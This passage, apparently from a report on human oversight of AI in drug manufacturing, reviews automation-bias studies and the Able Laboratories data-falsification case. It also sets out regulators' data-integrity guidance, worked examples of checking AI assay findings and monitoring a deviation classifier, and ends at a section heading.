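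A plant creates this imbalance if its software lets reviewers approve a finding with one click but requires a written justification to reject it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the ones the first group rejects. A plant could also require the same entry for approvals and rejections, such as the two times and the page they came from. That would slow every approval, but approving a finding would no longer take less work than rejecting it. The experiment tested neither this design nor written reasons, so it is only indirect evidence about forms that require reviewers to give reasons.

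The participants' attitude to AI was more clearly linked to their performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so telling reviewers to be sceptical might not have the same result. But it suggests that the team that chose an AI tool should not be the only one checking its findings. Beck and colleagues have a similar worry about AI researchers who evaluate AI systems themselves.

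Neither the bonus nor the AI's early record made a meaningful difference. Participants who had seen three wrong figures in a row were no better at catching the later errors than those who had seen three correct ones. A company therefore can't assume its reviewers will work out from a few cases how reliable a tool is.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

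The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound recommendations, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

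The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but part of it may have arisen because physicians given flawed recommendations did not get the correct ones that the other group received. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects. Either way, 20 hours of training did not enable the physicians to make up for the flawed recommendations.

Long experience reduces the errors that people make when AI suggestions are wrong, but doesn't prevent them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,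 the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

A quality reviewer who grades a deviation has a task similar to the radiologists', because the grade requires judgement and the reviewer sees the AI's suggestion before grading. However, the radiologists' numbers do not apply directly to compliance review. A mammogram can be ambiguous in a way that two recorded times are not, so a reviewer who opens the batch record should find it much easier to reject a wrong hold time than a radiologist does to reject a wrong grade. The radiologists are a closer match for a reviewer checking a grade of "minor" or the claim that "pump repair caused the delay".

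### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to make people think before they can accept an answer. *VArify* (2026) describes several designs that do this, called cognitive forcing functions. They may delay the AI's answer, ask for an initial judgement or prompt the user to consider alternatives. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) summarises an earlier experiment in which forcing functions made people accept fewer wrong answers. Participants also accepted fewer right ones, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Complaints are therefore likely when a plant introduces such a design, and they don't prove that the design has failed.

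Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, and the physicians had to rate whether each passage supported the LLM's answer before they could change their own.

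Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no group that reconsidered the question without the LLM, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering alone.

More worryingly, physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a passage supported the LLM's wrong one. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no passage supported the LLM, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. No passage could have truly supported a wrong answer, but Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question.

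The numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign supportive-looking passages at random, the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to recognise for other reasons. But the physicians had decided first, seen the source and rated it, and most of them still gave up a correct answer when the passage looked convincing. In the syrup case, the AI might support "no effect on quality expected" with a highlighted line saying that the batch passed its microbial test. The line would be genuine and relevant, but if staff took the sample before the delay, it would not show whether the extra time affected the batch.

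The study asked physicians whether a passage contained "enough information that supports the LLM's answer". A plant could ask a more specific question, such as "Does this passage give a result for syrup that stood at least 26 hours and 30 minutes?" A reviewer would then find it harder to answer yes for a passage that is merely on the right subject, though the study did not test such wording.

Showing reviewers the AI's answer later does not by itself solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Having reviewers decide first also gives a regulated company a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them. Doing this for every finding would amount to a full independent assessment. For severity grades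 it could take little extra work, since the software could show the evidence and hide only the AI's grade until the reviewer had chosen one.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to verify

Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers notice errors, although companies often hope they will help. *AI Consilium* summarises another study, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

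Fok and Weld (2023) offer a reason in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their example, an AI claims that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features that most influenced the AI describes how it reached its answer, but gives the person no comparable way to test that answer.

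Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three, the pair did better than either alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so it is unclear whether the explanation helped. The results fit the argument closely, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the five successes involved mazes and question answering, where a right answer can be unusually easy to confirm. A hold time is also easy to confirm, but a root cause or a severity grade usually is not.

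In the maze, a route that crosses a wall proves that the AI's explanation is wrong, but another route may still exist. Similarly, in compliance review, one quoted entry can prove that a batch broke a rule, but not that an 80-page record contains no breach. Explanations of this kind are therefore much better for confirming flags than for confirming clean results.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes of three sizes. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. For some participants it also highlighted its route, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The highlighted route made people less likely to accept wrong answers only in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone.

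The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, up, right" helped no more than the bare answer, because people had to trace each word on the maze. When the software coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. A paragraph of AI reasoning about the syrup resembles the written directions, because the reviewer must match each statement to the record. An image of the handwritten times beside the limit is closer to the coloured route.

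The researchers designed the explanations so that every error was visible, but real AI systems rarely show where they went wrong. An LLM that misreads a time may produce a consistent explanation of the wrong result. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites earlier research in which LLM-written explanations made people more likely to accept false claims. It also cites some evidence that people assess answers faster with retrieved passages than with the full text. These findings favour showing the original entry without AI commentary, with easy access to the surrounding pages.

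### Ten minutes or ten seconds

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off between effort and benefit. People check when checking takes little effort or a right answer is valuable to them, and otherwise tend to accept the AI's output. Suppose a reviewer has seven working hours and a quota of 100 findings a day. Accepting a summary takes ten seconds, reading the record takes ten minutes, and following a link to the relevant entry takes one minute. Suppose also that two in every 100 findings are wrong and that either kind of check would reveal the error.

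| What the reviewer does | Time for 100 findings | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the summary | 17 minutes | No errors found |
| Opens the linked entry | 1 hour 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Reads the whole record | 16 hours 40 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

The reviewer cannot read every record and meet the quota. Working without a break, they could read 41 records and would have to accept the other 59 based on their summaries. Reading the linked entry instead would fit in the time available, but it would reveal fewer errors than reading the whole record.

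The incentive is a problem even for a reviewer with time to spare. If *p* is the chance that a finding is wrong, *L* the loss to the reviewer from approving a wrong one, and *c* the extra cost of checking, then checking pays for the reviewer only when:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Reading the record takes 9 minutes 50 seconds longer than accepting the summary. With *p* at 2%, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if *L* is worth more than about eight hours of their time. A patient who takes a contaminated medicine loses far more than that, but the reviewer may never hear of it, whereas a manager will notice a missed quota the same day. A conscientious reviewer may check anyway, but a company that relies on this is asking its staff to act against the incentives it has set.

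The maze experiments support both sides of the inequality. Easier explanations lowered *c*, and people accepted fewer wrong answers. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze raised the benefit of being right, and people again accepted fewer wrong answers. Beck's bonus had no such effect, perhaps because it was small and only one participant in ten could win it, and because a bonus can't help people who don't understand the rule.

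*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified LLM output and 51% said they did so selectively, often depending on the consequences of an error. People may overstate how much they check, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues that recorded what participants opened. Each claim had two passages of evidence one click away. 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and three people opened none. This is the most encouraging result for linked quotations, although a person can open a passage without understanding it.

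A reviewer who can read only 41 of every 100 records has to choose which ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning that could help with that choice. In a randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three LLMs from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

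The trial can't show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light was responsible. In a plant, three LLMs that read the same bad scan might all misread an entry as 17:10, and the resulting green light would discourage the reviewer from opening the page. The lights are better suited to choosing which records to read first than which to skip.

### From short tasks to a signed batch record

Participants in Beck's experiment spent about nine minutes in total on the ten tables. A quality reviewer may check similar findings every day for years, long enough to get bored or to learn which mistakes the AI tends to make. Errors were also far more common than a company would tolerate in a working tool. They affected more than half of Beck's scored tables and half of the recommendations in the flawed sets that physicians received. People may miss more errors when errors are rare, so reviewers in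 a plant could do worse than the participants in these experiments.

No participant had a legal duty to check, or signed a record that an inspector might read. That accountability could make quality staff more careful than people in an experiment. Participants also had no batch waiting to ship and no manager asking when it would be ready, and that pressure could make quality staff less careful.

Pharmacists are more similar to quality staff than online workers or radiologists are. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 licensed pharmacists verify medicines in a simulated dispensing task. The AI advice appeared either with the clinical information or after it. However, the study examined trust in the AI, which can increase without reviewers catching more of its errors.

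The experiments with deliberately inserted errors all gave people a specific answer or case to judge. None asked them to search a long record that the AI had passed as clean and find a breach it had missed. A plant has to test its reviewers on its own records to learn how often they would find one.

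## Able Laboratories: checking a batch against its original records

Able Laboratories was a New Jersey company that made generic drugs, including heart medicines and prescription painkillers. It halted production in May 2005 and later recalled all 3,184 batches of its products. The company had reported passing results for drugs that had failed their tests, but the failing results were still in the laboratory's computer. Able's quality unit was responsible for finding faults in records that looked clean, a task that the experiments on AI output did not include. Regulators have since written detailed guidance on original records that a reviewer can use to check an AI's report of "no issues".

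### How failing results became passing ones

Able's laboratory relied on chromatography, a common way to measure how much of an ingredient a medicine contains. An instrument separates a dissolved sample into its ingredients and draws a curve with a peak for each one. The area under a peak is proportional to the amount of that ingredient. To measure the area, software draws a baseline under the peak, a step called integration. An analyst can redraw the baseline by hand, and lowering it slightly increases the measured area.

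FDA inspected Able from 2 May to 1 July 2005, after an employee had contacted the agency. The investigators then gave the company a Form 483, which lists what they observed but is not FDA's final judgement. In that form, FDA (2005) compared results in Able's electronic files with the ones the company had reported, as in these examples:

| Test | Limit | First result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
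| Share of the drug that dissolved from an atenolol tablet, a heart medicine | At least 85% | 30.9% | 102.8% |
| Atropine content of a tablet after 21 months | 80% to 120% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| Unknown impurities in a suppository after 12 months | At most 0.2% | 0.56% | 0.14% |

According to FDA, analysts and supervisors replaced failing results by swapping vials, cutting and pasting chromatography curves, and changing the settings that the software used to process the data. For one batch of a painkiller, an analyst changed the recorded sample weight until the result passed. For another, somebody pasted new headings onto the curves so that a reviewer would see the injections in the right order.

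As with the misread 17:10 in the syrup example, a reviewer who recalculated such a result from the reported weight and peak area would have found no mistake.

Able kept electronic records but signed its results on paper. The consultant R.D. McDowall explains in *How Able Are You?* (LCGC Europe, 2007) that the data system never overwrote a result. If an analyst processed one file three times, the system stored three results and recorded each step in an audit trail. An administrator could also have set the system to highlight every human intervention. FDA investigators used the stored results to reconstruct what had happened, but Able's quality unit had released batches without reviewing the electronic data or the audit trails.

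Patients also lost a safeguard because of the false results. In March 2004, Able asked FDA for permission to stop testing how evenly the ingredients of a painkiller had mixed. The company left out failing results from 12 batches, including a sample with 238.5% of the intended amount of one drug. FDA approved the request six months later.

Some people at Able, however, knew that the tidy paperwork was false. Shashikant Shah, the vice president in charge of quality, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in March 2007. FDA later barred him for five years from working for companies with drug applications. FDA's order, *Shashikant Shah* (2012), says that he supervised the falsification of test data. The US Department of Justice's criminal charge, *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, alleges that Shah also instructed a supervisor to have results falsified. By August 2007, six people from the quality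 control department had pleaded guilty, and their plea agreements described a "secret project" run from the top of the company, according to Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007). Shah also had a financial motive. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2007), alleged that he made $909,000 by selling Able shares while he knew about the testing problems.

A rule that Able's quality unit must read the audit trails would therefore have achieved little while Shah ran the unit. The case better supports the narrower claim that even an honest, careful reviewer cannot detect this kind of falsification from the reported results alone. The reviewer also needs to be independent of the people who produced the data.

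### What counts as the complete record

American law requires laboratory records to include "complete data derived from all tests". FDA's 2018 guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, interprets this to cover passing, failing and suspect results, and even obvious errors. A laboratory may exclude a failing result only if it documents a scientifically sound reason. Even then, the batch record sent to the quality unit should contain the original result and the investigation that justified excluding it.

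FDA calls a record dynamic if the user can interact with it, for instance by moving a baseline and recalculating the peak. A printout is static because it preserves one view of the data. Some balances and pH meters produce only a printout, which is then the original record. For dynamic data, FDA does not accept a printout as a substitute for the electronic file. In FDA's example, a printout from an infrared test, which identifies substances by the light they absorb, may leave out a contaminant if it does not show the full range.

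The British regulator, MHRA, takes the same position. In *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), a post on its inspectors' blog, it says that data review must include the raw data in its original form. It adds that reviewers who cannot open the electronic data remotely should leave their office to review it.

An AI that reads PDF reports works from static copies. It could have summarised Able's reports perfectly and still passed the atenolol tablet, because the reports did not include the 30.9% figure.

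The audit trail shows how the data in an electronic file came to be what they are. FDA compares reading it to looking at the crossings-out on a paper form. FDA expects whoever reviews a record to review its audit trail at the same time, which for release data means before the batch leaves the plant.

Regulators differ on who should review audit trails. FDA counts them among the records that the quality unit must review and approve. PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021), a guide for inspectors, calls for an independent review of critical audit trails but assigns it to the department that produced the data, with the quality unit verifying the review where necessary. That department understands its own data best, but at Able the laboratory's own supervisors had replaced the results, so FDA's approach is safer for the tests on which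 a batch's release depends.

Neither document is legally binding, although both interpret rules that are. Inspectors who follow the PIC/S guide would still treat a substitution like Able's as a critical deficiency, because the guide gives that classification to reporting a "desired" quality control result in place of an actual failing one.

### When staff may review only the exceptions

An audit trail can be long, and most of its entries are routine. MHRA's *GXP Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) allows reviewers to use an exception report instead of reading every login and keystroke. It defines this report as "a validated search tool that identifies and documents predetermined 'abnormal' data or actions". The reviewer then investigates what the report lists. This method is called review by exception, and PIC/S also recognises it.

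Suppose the syrup plant's laboratory defines five exceptions: a manual integration, a second result for the same sample, a changed weight, an aborted injection, and any change without a reason. Ordinary database software can search every record for them. Staff test the search on records that contain known examples of each exception, then lock it so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. If the report for a batch is empty, the reviewer knows that the software searched for these five exceptions and found none.

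MHRA also requires a company to validate the report for its own use instead of relying on the vendor's test data alone. The validation must show that the report follows the steps in the company's data-checking procedure. Reviewers must have enough knowledge and system access to look at the audit trails and raw data themselves. The table applies these conditions to the database search and to an LLM that reads a record and writes a summary.

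| Condition | Database search | LLM summary |
|---|---|---|
| The company defines the abnormalities beforehand | Yes, as a list | Only if the prompt contains such a list |
| The company validates the tool for its own use | Staff can test each rule on known cases | Staff need many more cases, because the same event can appear in many wordings |
| Nobody can change the tool unnoticed | The company locks the search | The company must also fix the model, prompt and settings, and control the vendor's updates |
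| The reviewer can reach the raw data | Yes, if the search links to the entry | Yes, if the summary links to the entry |

A summary that ends in "no issues" fails the first condition unless the company has specified what counts as an issue. Otherwise, the reader cannot tell whether the LLM searched for manual integrations and found none, or never considered them.

The definition requires a validated search tool but does not specify the technology, so an LLM might still qualify if a company gave it a fixed list of exceptions, locked the model, and showed on the company's own records that it found nearly all of them. An LLM could also notice things that a database search would miss, such as an analyst's comment that a peak "looked odd, so repeated". MHRA accepts that automated reports may reduce the checks people have to make. But the guidance dates from 2018 and does not set an acceptable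 rate of missed exceptions, so a company would have to justify its own.

Using both tools avoids most of this problem. The database search can find the exceptions, and the LLM can then group them, describe them and point out comments that deserve attention. An exception stays on the list even if the LLM describes it poorly.

The people whose work the report checks should not control the report. FDA recommends that a computer system's administrators be independent of the people responsible for its records. By the same reasoning, a laboratory supervisor should not be able to remove "manual integration" from the list of exceptions or edit the LLM's prompt.

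Even a well-designed report can only show what the system recorded. If an analyst at Able had run a bad sample and then swapped the vial, the first result would have remained in the files. But if the analyst had swapped the vial before the first injection, the computer would have recorded one normal test with a passing result, and neither a database search nor an LLM could have detected the swap from the data.

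The EU is revising its own rules on these subjects. In July 2025 the European Commission published drafts of Chapter 4 of its GMP guide, on documentation, and Annex 11, on computerised systems, together with a new annex on AI. According to the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the new Chapter 4 would require documents to remain complete and readable throughout their life, whether they are text, images, audio or video. The new Annex 11 would strengthen controls on audit trails, electronic signatures and security, and companies' oversight of their software suppliers. The consultation has closed, but the Commission's page on it gives no date for final versions, so companies will need to check which text is in force before citing one.

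### A worked example: an assay of 95.6%

In this invented example, an AI has read the test results for a batch of cough syrup and reports, "Assay 95.6%, within 95.0 to 105.0%, no issues." An assay measures the amount of active ingredient as a percentage of the amount stated on the label. A reviewer has to accept or reject the finding.

The reviewer first finds the original record, which is the electronic file in the chromatography system, not the PDF attached to the batch record. They log in under their own name. FDA allows shared read-only accounts, but a company must be able to trace a second-person review to a specific individual.

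Next, the reviewer confirms that the file belongs to this batch by comparing its batch and sample numbers with the laboratory's sample log. This check matters because Able's laboratory tested tablets it had logged as "special samples" and used the results for a different sample number, with no written procedure for doing so. The reviewer also notes which versions of the test method and the specification applied on the day of the test.

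The reviewer then repeats the calculation. The laboratory tested the syrup alongside a standard, which is a solution with a known content. The two solutions had the same nominal concentration, so the calculation needs only the two peak areas:

assay = (956,000 ÷ 1,000,000) × 100 = 95.6%

The AI's figure is correct. But the formula assumes that the standard was pure and that the laboratory weighed both substances accurately. The result is so close to the limit that if the standard were only 99.0% pure, the assay would be 94.6% and the batch would fail. The reviewer therefore checks the standard's certificate, which gives a purity of 100.0%, and finds that the weights match the balance printouts.

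A reviewer who stopped here would approve the finding. The audit trail contains the following entries:

| Time | Action | Reason given | Peak area | Assay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42 | Automatic integration | Not needed | 938,000 | 93.8% |
| 10:57 | Manual integration by the analyst | None | 956,000 | 95.6% |

The first result was below the limit. Fifteen minutes later, the analyst redrew the baseline by hand, which enlarged the peak by 1.9% and changed the result from a fail to a pass. The audit trail is missing the reason for the change and the name of anyone who authorised it, both of which PIC/S expects it to include.

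The reviewer now reads the rules directly, because the AI mentioned only the specification limits of 95.0% and 105.0%, which it applied correctly. In this example, the laboratory's integration procedure also requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval before an analyst redraws a baseline. FDA says that most laboratory analyses should not regularly need reprocessing, and that a laboratory that does reprocess data must follow a written procedure and keep every result. It also requires an investigation before a laboratory can exclude a failing result. The final number meets the specification, but the laboratory broke the other rules in obtaining it.

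None of this proves that the analyst was dishonest. Software can place a baseline badly, for instance where an air bubble has disturbed the curve, and correcting it may make the result more accurate. The reviewer should check an enlarged view of the curve to see whether the first baseline cut through the peak or followed it properly. If the first baseline was clearly wrong, the analyst probably had a good reason to change it and failed to write that reason down.

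A second test is whether the laboratory treated the standard in the same way. Suppose a chemist applies the analyst's manual baseline to the standard and its area rises from 1,000,000 to 1,019,000. The assay then becomes:

(956,000 ÷ 1,019,000) × 100 = 93.8%

The batch fails again, because the improvement came from measuring the sample by one method and the standard by another. That would be strong evidence against the 95.6% result, but the chemist would still need to determine which baseline was right for both curves.

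Other records could help show which result is true. The batch record shows whether the operators added the full amount of active ingredient. If they added 6% too little, the first result is probably the true one. The laboratory's files may contain other injections of the same sample that nobody reported. MHRA suggests asking whether the activity generated any data sets besides the one under review. Missing numbers can also be a clue. At Able, the log of laboratory notebooks had large, unexplained gaps in its numbering.

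The reviewer also lists what the AI did not receive. The software's input log shows that it received only the PDF report with the final result, so "No issues" meant only that the AI had found none in the PDF. The remedy is to supply the audit trail in future, or to stop the AI from drawing conclusions about data it hasn't seen. If the log had shown that the AI did receive the audit trail, the problem would be worse, because the AI might also have ignored manual integrations in other batches, and the plant would have to go back and check them.

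The reviewer rejects the finding, puts the batch on hold and asks for an investigation. They should not declare that the batch has failed, because the investigation may justify the second baseline. Until it does, the 93.8% remains an unexplained failing result.

The reviewer should not approve the result just because the analyst has filled in the missing reason. An explanation written afterwards can be useful evidence, but the record must show that it is late and leave the original blank entry visible. FDA prohibits testing new samples until one passes, which it calls "testing into compliance".

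A plant could reserve these steps for the tests that decide whether a batch is released, everything in the exception report, and a sample of the batches that the AI passed. In this example, the reviewer could have found the entry at 10:57 immediately with a simple search for manual integrations.

### What the review record should contain

MHRA asks for a record that states whether the reviewer found any issues, with the date and the reviewer's signature. A company could satisfy this with a form that reads "No issues found", a name and a date, which would reveal as little as the approvals in the grants and insurance cases. A more useful record of the syrup review would look like this:

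| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| The AI's finding | "Assay 95.6%, within 95.0 to 105.0%, no issues"; versions of the model and prompt |
| What the AI received | PDF report of the final result, without the audit trail |
| What the reviewer opened | Electronic data file and audit trail; specification, version 4; integration procedure, version 7; balance printouts; certificate for the standard |
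| Calculation | 95.6% from the final peak area, 93.8% from the first |
| Evidence against the finding | Manual integration at 10:57, without a reason or approval |
| Evidence for it | Weights and purity of the standard confirmed; no fault visible in the second baseline |
| Decision and reason | Rejected, because nobody has justified excluding the 93.8% |
| Action | Batch on hold, investigation opened |
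| Reviewer | Name, signature, date and time |

The 93.8% is evidence of a real review because it was not in the AI's summary, like the page number in the whaling museum example. When the company looks back over many such records, it can use the row on what the AI received to tell whether the AI was unreliable or had been given poor information.

Filling in nine rows for every clean result would take too long, and reviewers would soon start copying entries from one form to the next. Software can fill in most of the rows, including the versions, the AI's inputs and the files the reviewer opened. The reviewer should write the calculation, the evidence and the reason.

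### The same steps for a false flag

In a second invented example, the AI reports: "Assay 94.2%, below the limit of 95.0%. Out of specification. Major." The reviewer opens the electronic file and finds peak areas of 942,000 for the sample and 1,000,000 for the standard, so 94.2% is correct. The audit trail shows one automatic integration and no changes.

According to the sample log, the syrup came from an 18-month-old bottle in the plant's stability programme, which tests stored products to see how they age. The AI wrongly applied the 95.0% limit for batches at release because it had received only the release specification. The limit for the rest of the syrup's shelf life is 90.0%, so the result passes.

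Before rejecting the flag, the reviewer looks for evidence that something is wrong. The earlier results for this batch were 98.9% at release, 97.4% after six months and 95.9% after twelve. The content has been falling by about 1.6 percentage points every six months. At that rate, it would be about 92.6% when the syrup expires at 24 months, still above the limit. The reviewer rejects the flag, cites the shelf-life specification and records the trend.

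Rejecting a flag requires as much evidence as rejecting a finding of "no issues", and doing it carelessly can be more dangerous. Able investigated failing results for an attention-deficit drug, blamed the analyst's technique, and declared the results invalid. According to FDA, neither the investigation nor the analyst's notebook contained any documentation to justify this.

The reviewer should also report the wrong limit to whoever maintains the AI. Until the AI has the shelf-life specification, it will flag every ageing sample between 90.0% and 95.0%, and reviewers who keep rejecting those flags may eventually reject a correct one without opening the file.

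## A deviation classifier and Europe's draft Annex 22

A reviewer will eventually question an AI that keeps raising false flags because it applies the wrong limit to ageing samples, but an error that keeps producing reassuring results can last much longer. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant at TrustBridge Compliance, describes one in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column in Pharmaceutical Online.

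A European drug company that Bhandari advised had built an AI tool to classify deviations by risk. The tool read the description of an incident, put a few questions to the person who had reported it, and proposed a rating and text for the corrective and preventive action. The quality team approved every rating. In a periodic review, Bhandari and the client sorted a few months of ratings by site and noticed that one site had never received a rating above medium.

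That site packaged medicines, while the model had been trained on records from a sterile manufacturing site. According to Bhandari, the model relied on words from its training data, such as "sterile", and rated an incident low, or medium at best, when they were missing. Some of the packaging deviations deserved a high rating. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data was not used to train the model.

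The story rests on one practitioner's account of an unnamed client. He doesn't say how many deviations there were, how many were rated wrongly, or how anyone established that the missing words were the cause. The case is therefore not evidence of how common such failures are. The mechanism is ordinary, though, because a model that learns from examples has little basis for grading a kind of event absent from them.

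### Why every rating looked reasonable

Suppose a packaging operator reports, "Roll of labels for 10 mg tablets found beside the 5 mg line. Removed before the run started." The AI rates this medium. A reviewer could agree, because the staff found the roll in time. A more cautious reviewer might ask whether any of those labels had already gone onto bottles, and rate the incident high until somebody had counted them. The two-sentence report supports either rating, so "medium" would not look like an error.

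Bhandari concludes that some errors show up only when people look at a few hundred results together. That was true of his client's reviewers, but some individual ratings were also wrong, and a reviewer who graded the incidents before seeing the AI's answer might have caught them. Looking at many ratings together can still reveal a problem before anybody knows the right grade for any single incident.

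Suppose 12% of a site's deviations are truly high risk. If the deviations are independent of one another, the chance that *n* of them include no high-risk case is 0.88 to the power of *n*:

| Deviations at the site | Chance that none is high risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% |
| 25 | 4% |
| 36 | 1% |
| 50 | About 1 in 600 |
| 100 | About 3 in a million |

When none of 100 deviations is rated high, chance is not a plausible explanation. But a reviewer who approves them one at a time sees about 88 correct ratings and 12 that are too low, spread over several months.

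The result depends heavily on the assumed 12%. If only 2% of the packaging site's deviations were high risk, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be about 13%, and the company would need 228 deviations to bring that chance down to 1%. The company should therefore estimate the share from the site's own history, such as the ratings its staff gave before the AI arrived, rather than from the sterile plant. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that deviations are independent. One faulty sensor can cause 30 minor deviations in a week, and the company should count those as a single event.

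A normal share of high ratings would not prove that the ratings were right, either. A model that rated 12% of the packaging deviations high but chose the wrong ones would pass this test.

### Which groups to compare

The error would hardly have shown in company-wide figures. If the packaging site produced 100 of the company's 1,000 deviations, and 12% of deviations at every site were high risk, the missing high-risk ratings would have lowered the company-wide share only from 12% to 10.8%.

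The EU's draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, suggest several ways to divide a model's inputs into subgroups, including by site, equipment, product, and the type and severity of a defect. For a deviation classifier, a company might watch for patterns like these:

| Group | Pattern that should prompt an inquiry | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Site | No high ratings in 36 deviations, where staff used to rate 12% high | The model has not learned from this kind of work |
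| Type of deviation | Label mix-ups always get the same rating | The model ignores the details of the incident |
| Language of the report | Polish reports get lower ratings than similar English ones | The model misses important Polish terms |
| Model version | The share of high ratings halves after an update | The supplier changed how the model rates incidents |
| Reviewer | One reviewer changes no ratings, while colleagues with similar cases change 5% | The reviewer approves without checking |
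| Later events | Deviations with low ratings recur or lead to complaints | The ratings were too low |

The company should set the triggers before it looks at the results, because comparing enough groups will turn up something odd by chance. If it monitors 20 groups and a sound model would set off the trigger in each group 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a review is about 18%. If the rate is 5%, the chance is about 64%. In small groups, the triggers may instead miss a real problem. A site with ten deviations a year could easily have no high-risk ones, so somebody who knows the site needs to check its ratings individually.

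An inquiry should begin with the original records. A packaging expert could regrade 20 or 30 of the site's deviations without seeing the AI's ratings. If the expert agrees with the AI, the site may just have had a quiet period. If not, the company has to stop relying on the ratings there and recheck the deviations it has already closed. An incident rated too low may not have been fully investigated, and the affected batches could already be on sale.

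### What the draft would allow

Annex 22 would become part of the EU's GMP guide. A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S. It applies to AI in "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses it allows only models that are both static (they do not keep learning during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). It excludes generative AI, explicitly including LLMs.

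The draft allows LLMs in non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit the intended use. The rest of the annex is optional for such work.

Bhandari does not identify the kind of model his client used, but a tool that asks questions and drafts corrective actions could well contain an LLM. If it does, whether the draft would allow it depends on whether rating deviations is a critical use. The better argument is that it is, because a wrong rating that a reviewer accepts can prevent the investigation that would have found a dangerous batch. The company could argue that it isn't, because a person approves every rating.

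Excluding LLMs would not have prevented this failure. A static, deterministic classifier trained on the same sterile-site records could have made the same mistake, and would have repeated it every time it was given the same input. Determinism makes a model easier to test because the same input always produces the same rating, but that rating can still be wrong.

The stronger argument for the exclusion is that LLMs are hard to test. The draft requires companies to keep test data separate from the data used to develop a model, and Drapeau points out that nobody can prove this separation when the LLM's training text is unknown. This objection is weaker for a plant's confidential deviation records, which are unlikely to be in the training data of a vendor's model. It would be more serious if the company tested the LLM on published warning letters.

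### Tests that could have found the error

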